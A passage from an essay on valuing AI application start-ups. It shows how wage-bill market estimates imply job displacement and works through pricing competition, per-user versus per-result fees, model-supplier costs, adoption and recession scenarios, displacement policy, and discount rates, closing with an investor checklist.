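| Company's share of those sales | 10% | $180 million |

A common shortcut is to assume that the company will win just 1% of the wage bill, which sounds cautious and gives $1 billion.

An investor who uses the third line of the table is forecasting job displacement, even if the model doesn't use that term. If each worker costs $50,000 a year, the occupation has 2 million workers, and $12 billion equals 240,000 job-equivalents. The company's own customers account for a tenth of that, or 24,000.

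For a company with a tenth of the market to earn the shortcut's $1 billion, the whole market must be $10 billion. If AI is priced at 15% of the cost of the labour it replaces, it would have to replace $67 billion of labour. That is two thirds of the occupation, but AI can do only 40% of the work. Even if every customer adopted AI fully, the company would earn $600 million. Otherwise, to reach $1 billion, it would have to win 56% of the market, which very few start-ups do.

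The 15% price implies a capture multiplier of about 6.7 (1 ÷ 0.15). Stevens's two estimates from freelance spending, $0.03 and $0.30 of AI spending per dollar of labour, would put the company's revenue at $36 million or $360 million. The newsletter writer Linas thinks the $0.03 estimate should "haunt" every investor who found Bek's essay convincing, and it probably should worry them, even though it is imprecise.

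The model needs a separate line for revenue from work that nobody was previously paid to do. Bek points out that most large companies negotiate seriously only with their top 20% of suppliers, because it isn't worth paying people to haggle with the rest. If a company sells AI that negotiates with the rest, its customers have no existing wage budget for that work, and its price depends on the discounts it obtains. The AI displaces almost nobody, so adding this revenue to the wage-based estimate would overstate job losses.

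Suppose the exit comes in seven years and the buyer pays five times yearly revenue, or $900 million. Core2Learn's *Valuing Start-Up Businesses* cites a success rate of 21% for people founding their first company, so a 20% chance of reaching that exit is reasonable. The expected value at exit is then $180 million. Discounting it by 12% a year, to allow for the wait and for market-wide risk, gives about $81 million today, before any loss from issuing new shares. The same calculation starting from $1 billion of revenue gives $452 million, so an investor who used the shortcut would pay more than five times as much for the same company.

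### How much of the saving the seller keeps

The price is the assumption most likely to be too high, because competition can soon push it down toward the seller's cost, however much the customer saves. Suppose AI replaces $100 of labour and costs the seller $9 to provide, including a normal return on the money invested. The total gain is $91. At a price of $15, the seller keeps $6 and the customer keeps $85. A rival that uses the same AI model can offer $12, the first seller then has to match it, and both can keep cutting until the price is close to $9.

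This seems to have been the usual outcome in the past. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in US business kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, and the extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year as others copied or improved on the idea.

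In the example, the seller's $6 is 6.6% of the gain, close to Nordhaus's starting figure. If the seller's share fell to 2.2%, its profit would be $2 and the price $11. If the cost of providing the AI also fell from $9 to $3, the price would be about $5. AI would still replace $100 of labour, but the market's revenue would be a third of what it was at the $15 price.

Investors have overestimated before how much of the gain from innovation companies will keep. Nordhaus calculated that if companies in computing, software and telecommunications could keep 90% of the gain from faster innovation in the late 1990s, their value should have risen by $6 trillion, which is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At the share that innovators had historically kept, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

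Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average for the whole economy over half a century, so investors should not use it unadjusted in a model of one company. Drug makers with strong patents keep much more of the value they create than weather forecasters do. Damodaran expects AI sellers to hold their prices longer when they build products around a client's own data, because the client finds it harder to leave. An investor who assumes a price far above cost in the exit year should be able to name what will keep rivals out.

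Cheaper models don't always make the finished work cheaper. Dubach (2026) notes in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that an open model from China matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests at $0.10 per million input tokens instead of $3.00. But Cordle cites Gartner's estimate in *The AI Valuation Trap* that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary queries. At 30 times, the extra tokens would cancel the whole price difference.

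### Charging per user or per result

Most business software is priced per user, which works badly for a product that lets customers employ fewer people. A customer that pays $100 a month for each of its 100 support workers spends $120,000 a year. If AI lets it manage with 60 workers, the seller's revenue falls to $72,000. The seller would have to raise its price by two thirds to keep the same revenue, while the customer saves $2 million in labour costs.

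Charging for results avoids this. Sierra, which sells AI for customer support, charges for each ticket it resolves, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026). If a conversation costs $5 when a person handles it, the $2 million saving represents 400,000 conversations. A seller charging $1 for each would earn $400,000, more than three times the original per-user fees.

But payment by result also moves risk to the seller, which has to pay for failed attempts. Suppose the seller charges $1 per result and half its attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $0.20 in computing, each paid result costs $0.40 and the seller keeps $0.60. If harder cases raise the cost of an attempt to $0.40, it keeps only $0.20. The buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as a resolved call, since a caller who gives up looks much like one who is satisfied.

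A model of a company that charges per user needs a forecast of its customers' headcount, including cuts caused by other companies' AI. A payroll service or a recruitment tool can lose revenue when its customers cut staff, even if it sells no AI. Investors have already reacted to this possibility. The Decoder reports that new models and specialised AI tools helped set off a fall in traditional software shares, while investors were backing Anthropic on the theory that AI "captures labour spend".

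Software contracts protect prices less than they used to. In the Battery Ventures survey, 64% of contracts historically lasted more than two years, but only 29% of current ones do. A customer who signs for a year can ask for a lower price as soon as a rival offers one, so a model shouldn't hold today's price constant until the exit.

### Dependence on model suppliers

Most application companies rent their models from a few suppliers, and those suppliers can raise prices or compete with them directly. In the example, suppose the company with $180 million of revenue pays $72 million for access to models and $72 million for everything else, leaving a profit of $36 million. A 25% rise in model prices would cost it $18 million, or half its profit, unless it could switch to another model or pass the increase on to its customers.

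Model suppliers may well want to charge more. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Rolfes (2026) suggested in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, that Anthropic might earn a gross margin of only 15 to 25% on customers who send its models large volumes of work. These customers are typically companies that build products on the models. An application company can therefore lose margin in two ways at once, with rivals pushing its price down and a supplier pushing its costs up.

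AI bills are not always small compared with wages. DSHR (2026) mentions a four-person team at the start-up Swan AI with a $113,000 bill from Anthropic, which its founder proudly posted about. If the AI costs nearly as much as the worker, a vendor charging 15% of the wage would lose money on every sale.

Competition from suppliers affects the last step of the market estimate. Bek reports that every founder of an AI tool company is asking what happens when the next version of Claude makes their product "a feature". By Menlo's count, start-ups took 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. This count doesn't show that a new company can easily win share, because it leaves out AI features that established companies add to their existing software, and its total for start-ups probably includes business versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

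### Slow adoption, fast adoption and recession

Changing one assumption at a time is a poor way to test this kind of model because the assumptions are linked. If adoption is fast, more rivals will have entered and prices will be lower, while a company facing slow adoption may run out of money before enough customers adopt its product. Each scenario therefore needs its own combination of revenue and labour assumptions. The table below extends the earlier example in this way.

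| | Slow adoption | Central case | Fast adoption | Recession before the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by the exit year | 12% | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Labour cost displaced | $4.8 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion | $14 billion |
| Job-equivalents | 96,000 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 280,000 |
| Price as a share of savings | 20% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Company revenue | $96 million | $180 million | $192 million | $168 million |
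| Buyer pays, as a multiple of revenue | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of reaching the exit | 15% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Value today | $33 million | $81 million | $87 million | $23 million |

Fast adoption displaces twice as much labour as the central case but makes the company worth only 7% more. The lower price offsets most of the revenue gain from the extra volume, and a buyer pays less for each dollar of revenue once most of the market's growth is over. An investor who doubled adoption but kept the 15% price and the revenue multiple of five would value the company at $204 million, more than twice what they would get if they also lowered the price and multiple.

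In the recession scenario, AI displaces more labour than in the central case, but the company is worth less than a third as much. The scenario assumes higher adoption because Goldman's research found that employers make most of their technology-related job cuts in downturns. But in downturns customers also bargain hardest, new investment is scarce and buyers pay low prices for companies. So correctly forecasting a wave of displacement wouldn't guarantee a good return from the companies that sell the AI.

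An investor can combine the scenarios by weighting each by its probability. With 30% for slow adoption, 40% for the central case and 15% for each of the other two, the company is worth about $59 million, or 28% less than in the central case alone. These probabilities are guesses, but using only the central case assumes that the other scenarios won't happen, which is also a guess.

Investors who run thousands of random simulations face the same problem. Damodaran advises them to check whether inputs are correlated, and then either to vary only the more important one or to build the correlation into the simulation. Whether two inputs rise together or move in opposite directions is sometimes debatable. In scenarios for Anthropic in 2030, Rolfes pairs a gross margin below 35% with revenue of $150–200 billion, and a margin above 55% with $400–500 billion. Revenue and margin could rise together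 if strong demand lets the company use its computers more fully. But these scenarios leave out a price war that brings high revenue and thin margins, and employers would probably hand over the most work if AI were cheap.

### Losses that arrive together

Venture funds expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few successes to pay for the rest. This works best when the failures are unrelated. If a fund owns 20 companies and each independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. Now suppose there is a 15% chance of a recession that cuts each company's chance of success to 5%, and that the chance without a recession is slightly above 20%, so the average is still 20%. The chance that all of them fail rises to about 6%.

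Returns on start-ups do seem to have this shape. *Risk-Adjusting the Returns to Venture Capital* finds that the part of their returns that depends on the wider market resembles selling insurance against a fall in share prices. The seller collects a modest premium in most years and takes a large loss in a crash. Individual companies can produce enormous gains, but owning many of them doesn't remove the loss they share in a crash.

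A fund that invests heavily in AI also faces the risk that its models all depend on the same displacement forecast. If it owned 30 companies like the one in the example, each selling into a different US occupation of the same size, their market estimates would together assume 7.2 million displaced workers, or 4.5% of a workforce of 160 million. That is about half of Goldman's total for ten years, and the fund's partners may never have discussed whether they believe displacement will be that large. A simpler problem arises when two companies sell into the same occupation, because they can't both have the same customers.

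Displacement on that scale could also reduce customer spending. If half of those 7.2 million people were still out of work at the exit, they would be losing $180 billion a year in pay, about 0.6% of US GDP. Demand across the economy would fall by less, because employers and their customers would spend part of the money they saved. A company that sells to the people who lost their jobs, or to the agencies that used to recruit them, could lose a much larger share of its sales.

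Governments might also respond to job losses. Damodaran notes that the scenarios with the biggest markets for AI also have significant job losses, many of them in well-paid work. In the NYU Stern presentation, he expects some countries to require companies to keep people in jobs that AI could do, or to keep paying displaced employees for an extended period. He also expects more pressure for taxes on wealth and perhaps on income from AI. These are one valuation expert's expectations, given without probabilities, so they can justify including a policy scenario but not any particular number in it.

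The effect on the seller depends greatly on the kind of policy. Suppose an employer saves $42,500 a year by replacing a worker who costs $50,000 with AI that costs $7,500.

| Policy | Employer's saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | $42,500 |
| 20% tax on AI fees, passed on in full | $41,000 |
| Six months' pay for each dismissed worker | $17,500 |
| Twelve months' pay for each dismissed worker | A loss of $7,500 |

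The tax would hardly change an employer's decision, but a year's pay could delay it considerably. Employers could avoid the payment by waiting for people to leave, so sellers would do best in departments with high turnover. If an investor sees a 25% chance that such a law will cut exit-year adoption from 30% to 20%, expected adoption is 27.5% and the company's expected revenue falls from $180 million to $165 million. A strict law is presumably most likely in the fast-adoption scenario, where voters would notice the most job losses.

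### Cash flows or the discount rate

The discount rate converts future money into its value today. At 12% a year, $100 in seven years is worth about $45 now. In standard finance theory, the rate should rise only with market-wide risks, which investors can't avoid by owning many companies. The chance that one company's product fails belongs in its expected cash flows.

Venture capitalists mostly don't work this way. Damodaran lists typical target returns of 50 to 70% a year for start-ups and calls them arbitrarily high and unconnected to the actual risk in the business. Gompers and colleagues found that venture capital firms required 31% on average. Only 5% of firms gave market-wide risk more weight than company-specific risk, and 14% did the opposite.

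A high target rate can be a valid way to account for the chance of failure. In the central case, the company would be worth $900 million at exit if it succeeded. Multiplying that by a 20% chance of success and discounting at 12% gives $81 million. Discounting the full $900 million at 41% gives the same value. Multiplying by 20% and then discounting at 41% gives $16 million, which is too low because it counts the chance of failure twice.

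Damodaran advises analysts to keep the chance of failure out of the discount rate, and elsewhere warns against letting the rate become "the receptacle for all uncertainties". This advice applies especially well to labour effects because they have definite causes and dates, such as a law or a recession, which a single yearly rate can't represent. A higher rate also reduces the value of distant cash flows equally in every scenario, including those in which adoption goes well.

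An investor who has already included slow adoption as a scenario shouldn't also add five percentage points to the discount rate for uncertainty about AI. That would cut the value by another 26% for a risk the model already includes. For a recession, the lost revenue belongs in the cash flows, while the discount rate includes some extra return because the loss would come when the investor's other holdings were falling too. The 12% rate in the example is meant to include this extra return already.

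### When a model can leave labour effects out

Many early-stage investors would object that this is false precision. Nobody knows how many jobs AI will displace, and a company with six employees and no customers is far more likely to fail because its founders fall out than because of labour effects. Survey evidence supports them. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) reports that 92% of venture capitalists named the team as a factor in their failed investments. When choosing a company, 47% of firms considered the team the most important factor, while only 37% put any business factor first, including the market.

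An investor's view of the founding team often affects the estimate more than the speed of adoption does. In the example, going from slow to fast adoption doubles the company's revenue, but a different view of the team could easily change the chance of success from 5% to 30%, a factor of six.

If customers would buy a very young company's product without cutting any staff, a detailed labour forecast would take days to build and wouldn't change the decision on a small investment. Examples include a tool that finds security flaws and competes for existing software budgets, and a product that does work nobody was paid for before.

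It doesn't hold when the company's market estimate starts from a wage bill, because the model then already contains a labour forecast, whether or not the investor examines it. It also doesn't hold for a company that charges per user in a department likely to shrink, or for a fund with many companies that depend on the same change. Labour effects matter more in later funding rounds, when outright failure is less likely and most of the price depends on how large the market will become.

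### A short checklist

1. Calculate how much labour cost the revenue forecast displaces by the exit year, convert it into jobs, and check that it is less than AI could plausibly do.
2. Forecast replaced work, existing software budgets and new work separately.
3. Set the exit-year price from the cost of providing the finished work plus a margin, and name whatever will stop rivals from undercutting it.
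4. If the company charges per user, recalculate its revenue with 40% fewer users. If it charges per result, double the cost of an attempt.
5. Raise model suppliers' prices by 25% and see whether any profit is left.
6. Change adoption, price, exit value and the chance of success together in each scenario, and use the same scenarios for every company in the fund.
7. Put each risk in the cash flows or in the discount rate, and write down which.
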